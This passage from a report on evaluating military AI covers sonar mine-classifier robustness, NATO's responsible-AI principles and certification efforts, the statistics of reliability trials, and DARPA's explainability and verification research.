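When there are few sites, developers can train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each site has been the test site. Galusha, Dale and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional neural network target classification for underwater synthetic aperture sonar imagery*, used this kind of location-based test outside CMRE. CMRE's division by date is simpler but closer to real use, since a navy always trains on past surveys for future searches.

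The number of sites then matters more than the number of images. Suppose a classifier does well at all five of its test sites, and that someone chose these at random from all the places where the navy might work. If 45 per cent of those places were unsuitable for the classifier, it would still pass all five tests with a probability of:

0.55⁵ = 0.05, or 5 per cent

Five successes are therefore too few to rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that the classifier fails in almost half of all places. CMRE also did not choose its sites at random. Four of the five are in the Mediterranean, and the classifier performed worst at the only one outside it.

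### Retraining on a few new examples

To prepare for a new kind of mine or a new sonar, a developer can continue training an existing network on a few new examples. Williams (2019), in *Transfer Learning with SAS-Image Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Underwater Target Classification*, adapted networks trained to recognise mines so that they could recognise unexploded munitions, including with sonars of other frequencies and resolutions. The adapted networks did better than networks trained only on the limited new data.

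After moving to Penn State University, Williams examined how much the amount of new data matters. In *Deep Transfer Learning Across Targets and Sensors with Synthetic Aperture Sonar Data* (2023), he first trained a network on three geometric shapes and then retrained it to recognise a fourth, a rectangular block. With 1,213 examples of the block, retraining was faster than training from scratch, but the resulting network performed about the same. With only 50 examples, the retrained network performed clearly better. A test with a second sonar showed the same pattern.

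With 50 examples, the best result came after only 300 batches of 64 images, compared with 100,000 batches in the original training. Half of the images were targets, so the network processed 9,600 target images, or each of the 50 examples about 190 times. Too much retraining on so few examples would probably lead the network to memorise them.

Retraining can also make a network worse at recognising the shapes it was trained on earlier. When Williams included the old shapes in the retraining, the network recognised them as well as before. In the test with 50 examples, he left the old shapes out and reported results only for the new one. A navy that retrains a network this way should test it again on the older mines.

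These experiments varied the target or the sonar but not the seabed, so they are only indirect evidence that a few local samples would help on an unfamiliar coast. *Low-Shot Learning for Synthetic Aperture Sonar Image Classification* addresses that question more directly. It first trained networks on unlabelled images, including some from a laboratory sonar that works in air, and then on a few labelled underwater images. This worked better across various undersea environments than starting with photographs alone.

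Nearly everything the detector flags on a new coast is harmless, so an operator can quickly label 50 local rocks but may not find a single mine. A network retrained only on these rocks could learn to classify everything on the local seabed as harmless, including mines. The navy could lay dummy mines in part of the area and use some for retraining and the rest for testing, but in a war it may not have time.

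### Detecting unfamiliar images

When a sonar recognition system is used over a seabed unlike any in its training data, it should ideally report that its classifications may be unreliable. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024), a survey that covers robustness, draws on general methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs and on work with unfamiliar sonar images.

Gerg and Williams examined the numbers that each image produced in the last convolutional layer of their networks. In the network that used both the strength and the energy pattern of the signal, the images formed groups that closely matched the exercises they came from, although the network had not been given that information. The images did not form these groups in the network that used only signal strength.

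A detector based on the first network might therefore notice that the vehicle has reached a new kind of site, while one based on the second might not. But Gerg and Williams did not know what caused the groups, and suggested sediment type, seabed texture, or differences in how the sonar signal was processed in each exercise. If the cause was signal processing, the first detector could raise an alarm over a changed setting that doesn't affect accuracy, and miss a new type of sediment that does affect it.

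CMRE has tried a more specific check, in which the network estimates the quality of the sonar image as well as classifying the object. A low estimate means the classification may be unreliable. This check can detect the blur that caused problems off Ostend, but it would not flag a sharp image of an unfamiliar rock formation.

The system's response to a warning matters as much as the warning itself. If it discards a poor image, it will raise fewer false alarms but may miss a mine. Marking that part of the seabed as not yet searched is safer, but the survey will take longer.

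### Estimating performance during the mission

Suppose tests have shown that a classifier is 95 per cent accurate on flat sand and 70 per cent accurate on ripples. Its accuracy on a survey depends on how much of each the vehicle encounters. On a survey that is four-fifths sand, it is:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, or 90 per cent

On a survey that is four-fifths ripples, it is:

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.75, or 75 per cent

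The classifier is the same in both cases. If the navy requires 85 per cent accuracy, the system meets the requirement as long as ripples cover no more than two-fifths of the area. A commander cannot tell from a single accuracy figure from a past exercise whether the system will meet the requirement, but a vehicle that recognises ripples can work this out during the mission. The calculation assumes that objects are spread evenly over the area. Mine hunters would also do separate calculations for the share of mines found and for false alarms, because clutter is so common that a classifier can be 95 per cent accurate and still miss every mine.

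The estimate depends on recognising the seabed correctly. If the software mistakes a quarter of the ripples in the second survey for sand, it will count 40 per cent sand and 60 per cent ripples and predict an accuracy of 80 per cent instead of 75. Real seabeds often have no clear boundaries between types. *Addressing Seabed Characterization as Fuzzy Deep Learning Segmentation* (2025), from the Belgian Royal Military Academy, therefore trained networks with labels that allow a patch to belong partly to several types, which gave better results than ordinary labels.

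CMRE's version of the calculation is the *residual risk map*, which Dugelay and colleagues described in 2019. The software divides the search area into cells and estimates for each the probability that the recognition software would miss a target there. It does this in four steps:

1. It measures the distance from the sonar, the similarity between successive echoes and the texture of the image.
2. It compares these measurements with reference data from earlier surveys, in which the researchers knew how often the software found the targets.
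3. It calculates the probability of a miss and the uncertainty of that probability.
4. It combines the results when the vehicle, or another vehicle, covers the same cell again.

Each cell on the map shows the expected risk plus the uncertainty. For example, a cell with an expected risk of 10 per cent and an uncertainty of 5 percentage points shows 15 per cent, while one with 12 per cent and 1 point shows 13 per cent. The first cell appears more dangerous, although its expected risk is lower, because its estimate is more uncertain.

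A map from a 2018 exercise showed narrow bands of higher risk where the seabed had sand ripples and a strip of lower risk that MUSCLE had covered twice. How much a second pass helps depends on its direction. If the first pass has a 30 per cent chance of missing a mine and a second pass from a better angle has a 10 per cent chance, the chance that both miss it is only 3 per cent, provided the misses are independent. If the vehicle repeats its first track, the same ripple may hide the mine again and the second pass may add almost nothing.

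Dugelay and colleagues also used the map's data in a simulated mission. When the simulated vehicle found ripples, it changed the direction of its tracks to reduce the shadows. The simulation did not show whether a real vehicle would have found more mines.

To check a risk map, researchers could lay dummy mines and count how many the software misses. In cells where the map gives a 10 per cent chance of a miss, the software should miss about 4 out of 40. By chance alone, however, it could easily miss anywhere from one to eight, so even 40 dummy mines would give only a rough check of one risk level on one coast. The map also relies on reference data from earlier surveys, so its estimates, like the classifier's, may be wrong on types of seabed that those surveys did not include.

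### The trials off Portugal in 2022

In September 2022, CMRE took two vehicles to the exercises REP(MUS)22 and Dynamic Messenger 22 in the Atlantic. MUSCLE searched wide areas, and a smaller vehicle, BIONDo, carried an acoustic camera to identify objects. *Fully Automated MCM Missions with Heterogeneous Autonomous Assets During REP(MUS)22 and DYMS22* (Pailhas, Furfaro and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two vehicles demonstrated the full sequence from search to identification.

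The trials exposed a weakness that tests on ready-made image collections can't reveal. The older detection program found only 28 per cent of the targets. Even a perfect classifier would then have missed 72 per cent, because:

share of targets found = share detected × share of those classified correctly

The high AUC scores from 2018 measure only the second factor, because those tests used only images that the detector had already picked out.

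CMRE had developed a replacement with the French defence procurement agency. It applies eight classification networks to the whole sonar scene, so it needs no separate detector. With this method, 56 per cent of the targets received a score above 0.5, twice as many as with the earlier one. The improvement is promising but hard to judge, because Pailhas and colleagues do not give the number of targets or compare the two methods' false alarms, and a program can always find more targets by flagging more objects.

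The replacement also ran only after the mission, on stored data. A scene of 50 by 110 metres contains as many pixels as about 340 of the small images that Williams's networks classify. Although the networks are small, MUSCLE's graphics processor could not run all eight across such scenes while it was also turning echoes into images.

The network that estimates image quality ran in real time on board, though outside the main detection and classification chain. Ignoring objects in poor images removed about 20 per cent of the false alarms but also slightly reduced the share of targets classified correctly. The same network estimated whether each object's shape was a cylinder, a truncated cone, a wedge or something else. It was right for 64 per cent of the Manta mines and 48 per cent of the Rockan mines that it received, compared with about 25 per cent for random guessing. The estimates were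 accurate when the image quality was high.

Sea trials also test the handover between vehicles, including position errors that a score on stored images does not measure. BIONDo's camera has a range of 5 metres in its sharpest mode and 15 metres in its other mode. If MUSCLE reports a mine's position with an error of 20 metres, BIONDo may have to search for the mine again, even though the classifier was right.

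### Work since 2025, and the search for submarines

CMRE returned to the same two exercises off Portugal in September 2025. It says such demonstrations let military operators try new technology and give feedback, and let the centre pass its work on to nations and their industries. Measuring accuracy is a different purpose, and a successful demonstration may include too few mines to give a useful detection rate. According to CMRE, the mine programme still aims to improve sensors for difficult environments, speed up operations by using several cooperating vehicles, and keep people out of the minefield.

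The centre's annual report for 2025 lists autonomous anti-submarine warfare as another core area. CMRE also gave the STO's board a printed document with a higher classification, so the public report is incomplete. The gap probably matters more for submarines than for mines, since data on how a navy detects submarines would help an opponent hide its own.

The mine-hunting results are a poor guide to how well machine learning would recognise submarines. MUSCLE records thousands of pixels of a stationary object within 140 metres. A sonar that searches for submarines over many kilometres may receive only a few echoes from each pulse, and wrecks, underwater ridges and shoals of fish can return similar ones, so the software has to follow the echoes over time and judge whether they move like a submarine. Differences in water temperature also bend the path of the sound, so a system trained on summer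 data can face a distribution shift in the same place in winter.

### Dummy mines and real ones

The targets in exercises are also usually dummies recently lowered to the seabed, a limitation that adding sites would not remove. One example image in Williams's 2018 paper shows a cylinder with its deployment chains still attached. If many training targets had such chains, a network could learn to rely on them and then do worse on an enemy mine without them. Researchers could test for this by removing the chains from some dummies.

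Real mines may also have lain in the sea for months and be covered in marine growth or sand. MUSCLE's high-frequency sound shows mainly the surface of the seabed, so no classifier can detect a fully buried mine in its images. In 2019, CMRE was building a low-frequency sonar to find buried mines, because lower frequencies penetrate further into the seabed. A network for that sonar would need new training images, and buried dummy mines are harder to lay and to find again than ones on open sand.

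## Assessing systems against NATO's principles of responsible use

Sonar researchers can count the dummy mines their software misses, but that count doesn't determine how many misses are acceptable or who should decide. To address such questions across military AI, NATO's defence ministers endorsed six principles of responsible use in October 2021 as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. NATO has since set up a review board, announced a certification standard, helped write a toolkit and promised an alliance-wide system of testing. But it has not published a finished standard or a threshold that systems must meet.

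### The six principles

In the public summary of the strategy, NATO and its members commit themselves to these principles for every AI application they develop or consider for deployment:

1. Lawfulness: they will develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law where these apply.
2. Responsibility and accountability: people will exercise appropriate judgement and care, and there will be clear human responsibility.
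3. Explainability and traceability: applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with ways to verify, assess and validate them at NATO or national level.
4. Reliability: each application will have explicit, well-defined uses, and its safety, security and robustness will be subject to testing within those uses throughout its life.
5. Governability: people will be able to interact with the system properly, detect and avoid unintended consequences, and disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.
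6. Bias mitigation: developers and users will take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

Most of the principles' wording leaves a lot to judgement. An operator, a programmer and a judge, for instance, need to understand different things about a system before it is "appropriately understandable" to them. The reliability principle comes closest to a test instruction, because a tester can design a trial around the system's defined use.

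The principles are a baseline and leave existing legal obligations unchanged. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024), they strongly reflect the five that the US Defense Department adopted in 2020. In the same strategy, NATO promised to assess risks or impacts before deploying AI and called for security audits to stress-test systems. The public summary does not specify what result would stop a deployment.

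### The review board and its certification standard

In October 2022, NATO set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB) to put the principles into practice. Each member country nominates one expert, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. NATO (2022) named a certification standard for responsible AI as one of the board's key products and described it as a "process standard".

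A process standard governs how people work, for example whether they recorded where their data came from and who approved the risks. A performance standard would require a result, such as finding 95 per cent of the vehicles in a test. A team can follow every step of a process standard and still build an inaccurate classifier.

NATO told the board that its work must not create "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. Only the alliance's own commands and agencies would have to comply with the standard. Their project leaders periodically assess their own projects against the principles. Member countries can choose whether to use the board's products. They own most of the alliance's weapons, so the standard would not be mandatory for the systems whose errors could do the most harm.

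The board met on 7 February 2023 to start work on the standard, which was due by the end of that year. NATO (2023) said the standard would include quality controls, cover both AI and data projects, and turn the principles into concrete checks, notably for governability, traceability and reliability.

NATO's main public accounts do not show that it ever issued the standard. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a presentation from NATO headquarters, listed the alliance's policy milestones in May 2024 but included no finished standard. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026) runs to July 2026 and records that work on the standard began, but not that it was completed. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), from the EU's European Defence Agency, lists 56 relevant standards in an annex, none of them from NATO.

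NATO may have issued the standard for internal use or absorbed it into other guidance, so this silence does not prove that it was abandoned. David van Weel, then a NATO assistant secretary general, acknowledged when presenting the 2021 strategy that the alliance was "not known" for "publishing a lot", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Outsiders know the standard's intended form and purpose, but not its questions, tests or pass marks.

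### The toolkit developed with the Pentagon

In late 2024, Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, said that his team had developed a version of its toolkit with NATO and matched it to NATO's principles. He told Breaking Defense that NATO's version was not public (*Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*).

The American original gives some idea of what NATO's version may contain. The Pentagon published it in November 2023 as an interactive checklist that takes programme managers through the relevant laws, ethics and good practice. The *Responsible AI Toolkit* guide on Tradewind AI, the Pentagon's website for AI suppliers and buyers, describes how the checklist selects the parts relevant to each user's role, such as programme manager or model developer.

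CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024) lists examples of the documents and tools involved, including harm analyses, lists of common failures, impact assessments, and data and model cards, which help people trace data sources and identify a model's limits. A planner preparing for a winter operation could learn from a model card that all the training images were taken in summer, but someone would still have to measure how much the model's accuracy falls in snow.

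The public toolkit has since appeared under other names, including AI Assurance Toolkit. An earlier description by Tradewind AI mentions "potential risks and ethical considerations", while the very similar description of the AI Assurance Toolkit mentions only potential risks. The new wording may reflect a change in emphasis, but it does not show whether the questions changed or whether NATO changed its own version.

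### Testing commitments since 2024

Allied leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024. Its intended outcomes include "key elements" of an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. These would use the test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. In 2021, NATO had written only that national test centres "could" support its plans for AI.

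By March 2024, DIANA had expanded its network of test centres from 90 to 182. DIANA works on many technologies, so probably only some of these centres can test AI.

The revised strategy's most specific requirement is that allied facilities be able to determine whether armed forces can use an AI application safely and in line with the principles. The facilities are to test under varied technological, procedural and operational conditions. NATO acknowledges that it needs to learn more about the available testers, laboratories and certification bodies, and then develop a "baseline recommendation" on testing and certification. If the DARB had finished its standard on time, NATO would probably have mentioned it in the strategy. The public text sets no deadline for the testing system and no error limit, and it does not require an independent test before deployment.

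Later decisions put more weight on speed. In June 2025, allied leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technology into their armed forces within 24 months. The plan is meant to help members accept risk, but also to create "NATO standards of approval" that build trust. That August, NATO approved a public version of its Data Quality Framework (NATO, 2025). Better data can prevent some failures, but armed forces still have to test the finished system.

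Six members also agreed in June 2025 to create a network of NATO Innovation Ranges. The range in Latvia, which specialises in uncrewed systems, launched its first campaign of testing, evaluation, validation and verification in March 2026. This is the clearest public sign that the testing commitments are leading to trials, although NATO's timeline includes no results or information on whether the testers applied the principles.

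At their summit in July 2026, the leaders also announced a marketplace for "NATO-tested" counter-drone systems. A buyer will need to know what NATO tested, because a system that connects to an allied network by radio may still be unable to tell a drone from a bird.

### From a principle to a test

To turn a principle into a test, someone has to make a claim about a particular system and choose a property to measure. They then have to set the conditions and the threshold, decide what evidence counts, and appoint an assessor.

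The table does this for a hypothetical program that finds vehicles in drone video and reports them to an analyst. The thresholds are examples, since NATO has not published any.

| Principle | Claim | Property and conditions | Threshold | Evidence | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | The planned use is legal | No direct measure, but error rates on civilian vehicles inform the review | None in numbers | Signed legal review | Military lawyers |
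| Responsibility and accountability | A named person answers for each report | Share of reports from an exercise with a complete record | 100 out of 100 | Logs and written duties | Inspector from outside the unit |
| Explainability and traceability | Staff can reconstruct an output and recognise errors | Share of outputs reproduced from stored data; share of errors that analysts catch | All outputs; more errors caught with explanations than without | Repeat runs and a user trial | Test centre |
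| Reliability | The program labels vehicles correctly in its defined use | Error rate with the cameras, terrain and weather of that use | Below 1%, at 95% confidence | Independent trials | Test centre |
| Governability | Operators notice misbehaviour and stop it | Share of planted faults stopped within 30 seconds, at normal workload | At least 95% | Exercise with planted faults | Test centre with military users |
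| Bias mitigation | Developers looked for unintended bias and reduced it | Differences in error rates between groups of people or places | No agreed number | Data records and results by group | Data specialists and lawyers |

Assessing a system against the principle of lawfulness produces a documented decision. Suppose the program labels 2 per cent of civilian buses as military trucks. That may be acceptable if an analyst uses the label only to decide where to point a better camera, but not if a commander intends to attack based on the label alone. Lawyers need the error rate for their review, but no error rate makes every use of the program legal.

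To assess responsibility, an inspector can check whether each report has a name, a time and a software version attached. But an officer who approves 500 reports in an hour may leave complete records without exercising the "judgment and care" that the principle requires.

Explainability and traceability, which together form NATO's third principle, need different tests because a program can reproduce its outputs and still be impossible to understand. Testers can measure traceability fairly easily by running stored inputs through the stored version of the program and checking whether they get the same outputs. For explainability, they need to test whether the explanations accurately describe how the program produced its outputs and whether they help users catch errors.

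Testers can measure governability, but they could easily check only that the off switch works and overlook whether operators notice faults. Suppose they plant 20 faults during an exercise. The operators notice 12 of them, and the off switch works all 12 times, so the operators stop 60 per cent of the faults. With so few trials, the true share could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent.

Bias also produces numbers, but testers have to decide which ones should be equal. Consider a system that flags people at a checkpoint for a search. In both of two groups, it flags 90 per cent of those carrying weapons and 5 per cent of those who are not. If 10 per cent of group A carry weapons, the share of flagged people in that group who really have one is:

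(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.67, or 67 per cent

If only 1 per cent of group B carry weapons, the same calculation shows that just 15 per cent of the people flagged in that group are armed, even though the error rates are equal. Someone has to decide whether this counts as unintended bias. The principle requires only "proactive steps" to minimise bias, so a documented effort could satisfy it even if a large difference remained.

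Governability, traceability and reliability, the three areas that NATO singled out in February 2023, are also the easiest to measure. A standard limited to them would be more practical, but a system could meet it and still be unlawful to use for a particular purpose.

### How many trials reliability needs

Testers can calculate how many trials a claim about reliability requires. If a program has an error rate p and the trials are independent, the probability that it makes no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough trials that a program with a rate of 1 per cent would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time:

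0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

They therefore need 299 trials without an error. A program with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would pass such a test at most one time in 20. Passing does not mean that the program has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

A rule that allows no errors also rejects many good programs. Testers can reduce this problem by running more trials and allowing one or two errors.

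| Errors allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

Even a program ten times better than required fails the shortest test about a quarter of the time. A supplier could fairly call that an unnecessary barrier. A longer test would address this without weakening the requirement.

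Repeated attempts make the test too easy to pass. A program with an error rate of exactly 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing once, but a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even with new images each time. Testers should therefore record every attempt, including any that the supplier calls a rehearsal.

The 299 trials also have to be independent. If they are 299 video frames of ten trucks, and the program treats each truck the same way in every frame, they amount to only ten trials. Ten successes support only the claim that the error rate is below about 26 per cent.

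Most importantly, the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If the defined use covers four seasons, three types of terrain, and both day and night, there are 24 combinations, and 299 trials spread evenly give about 12 for each. An error-free result would support the 1 per cent claim for an even mix of these conditions. For any one combination, such as snowy forest at night, it would rule out only error rates above about 22 per cent, and an enemy can choose to move in those conditions.

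Supporting the 1 per cent claim separately for every combination would take 24 × 299 = 7,176 trials. At 30 trials a day, that is about eight months, a third of the 24 months the allies allow for adopting a new product. If the developers change the model every three months, each version will be replaced before its tests are finished. Mathematical proofs can replace some of these trials, but only for the kinds of change they cover.

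This approach becomes impractical when the acceptable error rate is very low. If a commander can accept only one error in 100,000 cases, testers need almost 300,000 trials without an error. For such a system, it is more realistic to add other protections, such as a second sensor or a restriction on its use, than to rely on testing alone.

### The European Defence Agency's ten levels

The European Defence Agency has published more detail than NATO on how to organise these tests. EU defence ministries approved its 106-page white paper in December 2024, according to a contributor's entry in Delft University of Technology's research portal. The agency published the paper with annexes in May 2025.

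One annex to the European Defence Agency's white paper criticises the usual practice of training and testing a model on a few carefully selected datasets, in isolation from the larger system that will contain it. It proposes a process with ten levels, from a first idea at Level 0 to monitoring at Level 9. The first four show how the demands increase:

- At Level 0, the developers need no data. The head of the laboratory or team usually reviews the mathematics and the possible military use.
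- At Level 1, they run small experiments on sample data, which can be synthetic. The research team and technical reviewers from the military customer assess the results.
- At Level 2, they test in simulated environments and write formal research requirements, each with steps for verification and validation. Other people must be able to reproduce the analysis.
- At Level 3, they build a well-documented prototype, and specialists in applied AI and engineering review the code, interfaces and data management.

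The annex also describes a way to handle an "infinite test space", meaning too many conditions to test. Developers first identify circumstances that make failure more likely. An expert then proposes a cause and checks it against data and simulations. The developers use confirmed causes to group similar scenarios.

Suppose the vehicle finder makes most of its errors early and late in the day, and an expert suspects that long shadows make neighbouring vehicles look like one. If experiments confirm this, the testers can group scenes by shadow length instead of by season and hour. Reducing 24 combinations to four groups would cut the number of trials from 7,176 to 1,196.

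This saving depends on the expert being right. If the real cause is dew on the camera lens, a group of scenes with long shadows will include both dry and wet mornings, and good results on the dry ones can hide the fault. The annex therefore also requires a risk assessment for scenarios that the developers did not consider or test.

The European Defence Agency's approach is easier to check than NATO's principles because each early level specifies both the data and the reviewers. One of the agency's annexes defines properties of trustworthy AI and gives metrics for them. For one property, the agency tells testers to measure delays, errors and deviations, to introduce errors and to simulate attacks, but sets no limit on errors. Another annex contains use cases that link military tasks to numbered requirements, such as giving the operator a clear view of the system's status.

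None of this is a binding certification scheme. The agency presents the ten levels as an example, and the first reviewers work close to the project. About half of the 56 standards on the agency's list were still in preparation in May 2025. Most EU countries also belong to NATO, so their ministries have a practical reason to want one set of tests that both organisations accept.

### Self-assessment and independent audit

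*What boards should demand from AI* (Legara, 2026), an article for company directors, distinguishes risk assessment, audit and assurance, which people often confuse. In a risk assessment, an organisation examines for itself what could go wrong. An audit is an independent check against a defined standard, and assurance is the formal conclusion that outsiders can rely on. The project reviews that NATO announced in 2022 are self-assessments, and NATO has published no standard that an outside auditor could check them against.

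Self-assessment has several advantages over an external audit. The developers know where they took shortcuts, already have access to the classified data, and can correct a bad dataset in the first month, long before an auditor would arrive. They can also repeat the assessment after every change to the model, whereas an audit may describe a version no longer in use.

The obvious weakness is that a team with a deadline is judging its own work. Even without lying, it can choose easy test conditions or treat a serious failure as an exception. Toolkits do not necessarily prevent this, because a completed checklist does not always mean the answers are right. RAIUK's *Frameworks and Toolkits* (2025), from a British research programme on responsible AI, found a lack of evidence on how people use such tools and what works, and warned of "superficial compliance".

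The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) gives the public a high-level overview of the ministry's work on responsible AI. Readers can hold the ministry to what it publishes, but they cannot use the overview to check a particular system's error rate.

NATO already uses independent assessment in cybersecurity. *Cybersecurity Standards According to NATO Requirements* (2026), from the Lithuanian university MRU, explains that a designated authority must certify a system's security before anyone may deploy it on NATO-controlled infrastructure. The decision-support tool ANTICIPE had to go through security accreditation before its exercise. Accreditors assess how well a system protects information, not whether it finds the right warnings. But the procedure shows that NATO can let an outside authority stop a project, even when the rules are classified.

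Allies also have a practical reason to want independent tests. According to Breaking Defense, Johnson told a Pentagon conference on responsible AI that if countries align their procedures, one may not have to repeat another's certification. This would save time only if the second country trusts the first one's result. A Norwegian commander has more reason to trust a trial by testers with no stake in the result than a French supplier's favourable assessment of its own software.

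Audits may be delayed because few people understand machine learning, know the military task and hold the right clearance. Auditors may also check only what is easy to document. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that Legara recommends as a possible basis for audits, concerns how an organisation manages AI, and a well-managed company could still sell a classifier that fails in fog. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for auditors' competence, but auditors would still need military test images.

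It is probably best to let teams assess themselves during development and to require an independent trial before a system can influence the use of force. The testers could work for another part of the same defence ministry, as long as the project's managers do not control their budget or careers. The testers should use images the developers have never seen and choose the difficult conditions themselves.

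Countries may not want to show each other those images, which could reveal their sensors and the conditions in which a system fails. They could instead share a certificate listing the software version, vehicle types, conditions, number of independent trials and number of errors. An ally would learn much more from "No errors in 299 trials, in daylight and without snow" than from "complies with the reliability principle", and would know that it has to run its own trials before using the system in snow.

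## How DARPA's programmes produced their evidence, compared with NATO's

DARPA, the US defence research agency, plans its tests before the research starts, and for some programmes it names an outside evaluator. A NATO research group usually works with whatever methods and data its members bring. DARPA's approach has produced controlled user studies, mathematical proofs and free test software on the problems NATO's groups study. But its public accounts contain few measurements from its vehicle demonstrations, and its summary of its work on adversarial attacks contains none for the defences it funded.

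### A programme manager, rival teams and fixed phases

At DARPA, a programme manager chooses a problem and invites proposals. David Gunning did this for the Explainable AI programme, XAI. His briefing for possible bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), already covered the challenge problems, the evaluation, the schedule and the products that teams would have to deliver.

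*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, reports that XAI began in May 2017. Eleven teams from universities and companies developed explanation methods, and another team studied the psychology of explanation. The first phase lasted 18 months and the second 30.

The developers followed three strategies in parallel, so the programme did not depend on any one idea working. Some altered deep networks to make their features easier to explain, and others built models with a readable structure. The rest treated a finished model as a black box and inferred a simpler model from its behaviour, as LIME does.

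The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. It wanted each team to compare four conditions: the team's system with all its explanations, with some of them and with none, and an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. The ordinary system matters because making a model explainable can reduce its accuracy. If users decided correctly 70 per cent of the time with the new system alone, 78 per cent with its explanations and 80 per cent with the ordinary system, the explanations would have helped, but users would still be better off with the ordinary system.

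The evaluator was only partly separate from the developers and the programme. In the first phase, the laboratory supplied a template, but the developers chose their own test problems and ran their own experiments. David Aha, who led the evaluation team, co-wrote the programme's public account with Gunning. The teams' tasks ranged from driving simulators to cooking videos, so nobody could rank the eleven methods by their scores.

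### When explanations helped users

One of the best-documented XAI studies is *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), from the research institute SRI and the University of California, San Diego. Participants saw a photograph and a question about it, such as what a man in the picture was doing, and predicted whether an AI system would answer correctly. Of the six groups of 15 people, one saw no explanations, four saw different kinds, such as heatmaps or short descriptions, and one saw every kind.

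People who saw explanations predicted more accurately whether the system would succeed, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the system was wrong. When it was right, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 6 per cent of the time (p = 0.061). This pattern is useful to an analyst, who most needs help with the system's mistakes.

But when the system was wrong, people who rated the explanations as more helpful made worse predictions. A developer who relied only on users' ratings could therefore choose the most misleading explanations. The group that saw every kind of explanation did no better than the others. In interviews, participants complained of too much information and of explanations that contradicted each other.

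The result is less certain than the 10,513 trials suggest, because the team used a chi-squared test, which assumes that trials are independent. Trials by the same person are not independent, since someone who is good at the task will do well in most of them. Some explanations also used labels and descriptions that people had written for the photographs. A new drone image would not come with these, so those explanations might be much poorer in military use.

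The explanations also took time. In sessions of up to an hour, people without explanations completed an average of 275 trials, while those who saw every kind of explanation completed 56. Part of the difference came from having to rate each explanation, but it still supports Wood's concern that an operator with only seconds to decide may not have time to use explanations.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team led by the company Charles River Analytics trained a program to play the Atari game Amidar. The program finished most of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies, but the team's explanation software could not find sensible reasons for its moves. The researchers first looked for a bug in that software. Then they changed the game by removing enemies, moving the player and marking parts of the board as already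 visited. The program's score collapsed each time, even when the change made the game easier.

The program had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule to explain. The failed explanation led the team to this weakness, which had not shown in the ordinary score. More varied training reduced the problem in another game, much as domain randomisation did in the French radar experiments. After training on 10,000 versions of that game, one learning method coped with 90 per cent of new versions and another with 80 per cent.

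For their main user study, Druce and colleagues built a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. A player defended a base with two groups of five soldiers and could hand one group to an AI. The researchers deliberately made the AI fail in about a third of the attacks. For example, it might stop shooting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers.

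Players understood the AI better and scored higher after seeing explanations. The team found no evidence of a significant improvement without them. Some players learned to lure enemies out of the bottom left quarter so they could keep using the AI where it would otherwise have failed. In a military system, an explanation that reveals a consistent weakness might similarly help a planner choose a different route or sensor angle.

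However, the planted failures were unusually easy to explain because each followed a short rule about things visible on the screen. A radar classifier, by contrast, may fail because of a combination of many faint echoes that people have no name for. The players also had a guided introduction and read explanations aloud, which is realistic in training but not during an attack. If every player first played without the explanations and then with them, practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

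Many players formed wrong ideas about the AI that were hard to change. Some wanted to stop using it after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. One player thought the AI was "scared of the big enemies". All the players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II, and their expectations came partly from commercial games. Soldiers may similarly bring expectations from older equipment.

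In a 2021 retrospective on the whole programme, Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for the help to matter. The effort of understanding an explanation could also make users perform worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. This agrees with the SRI team's result but does not independently confirm it, because the retrospective draws on the XAI teams' own studies.

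Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that people tended to decide more accurately when they saw an AI's prediction, but found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation helped further. Explanations probably help much more when a system's errors follow a pattern that users can learn.

### How to prove a limit on a network's output

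DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which dealt with vehicles that use machine learning, included *formal verification* among its methods. Formal verification can sometimes show what a network will do with inputs that nobody has tried, which a user study cannot, by calculating limits that hold for every input in a range.

Suppose a tiny network turns the brightness x of a taxiway's centre line into a steering command y. It has two neurons, each of which replaces any negative result with zero:

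h₁ = max(0, 2x)

h₂ = max(0, x + 0.5)

y = h₁ − h₂

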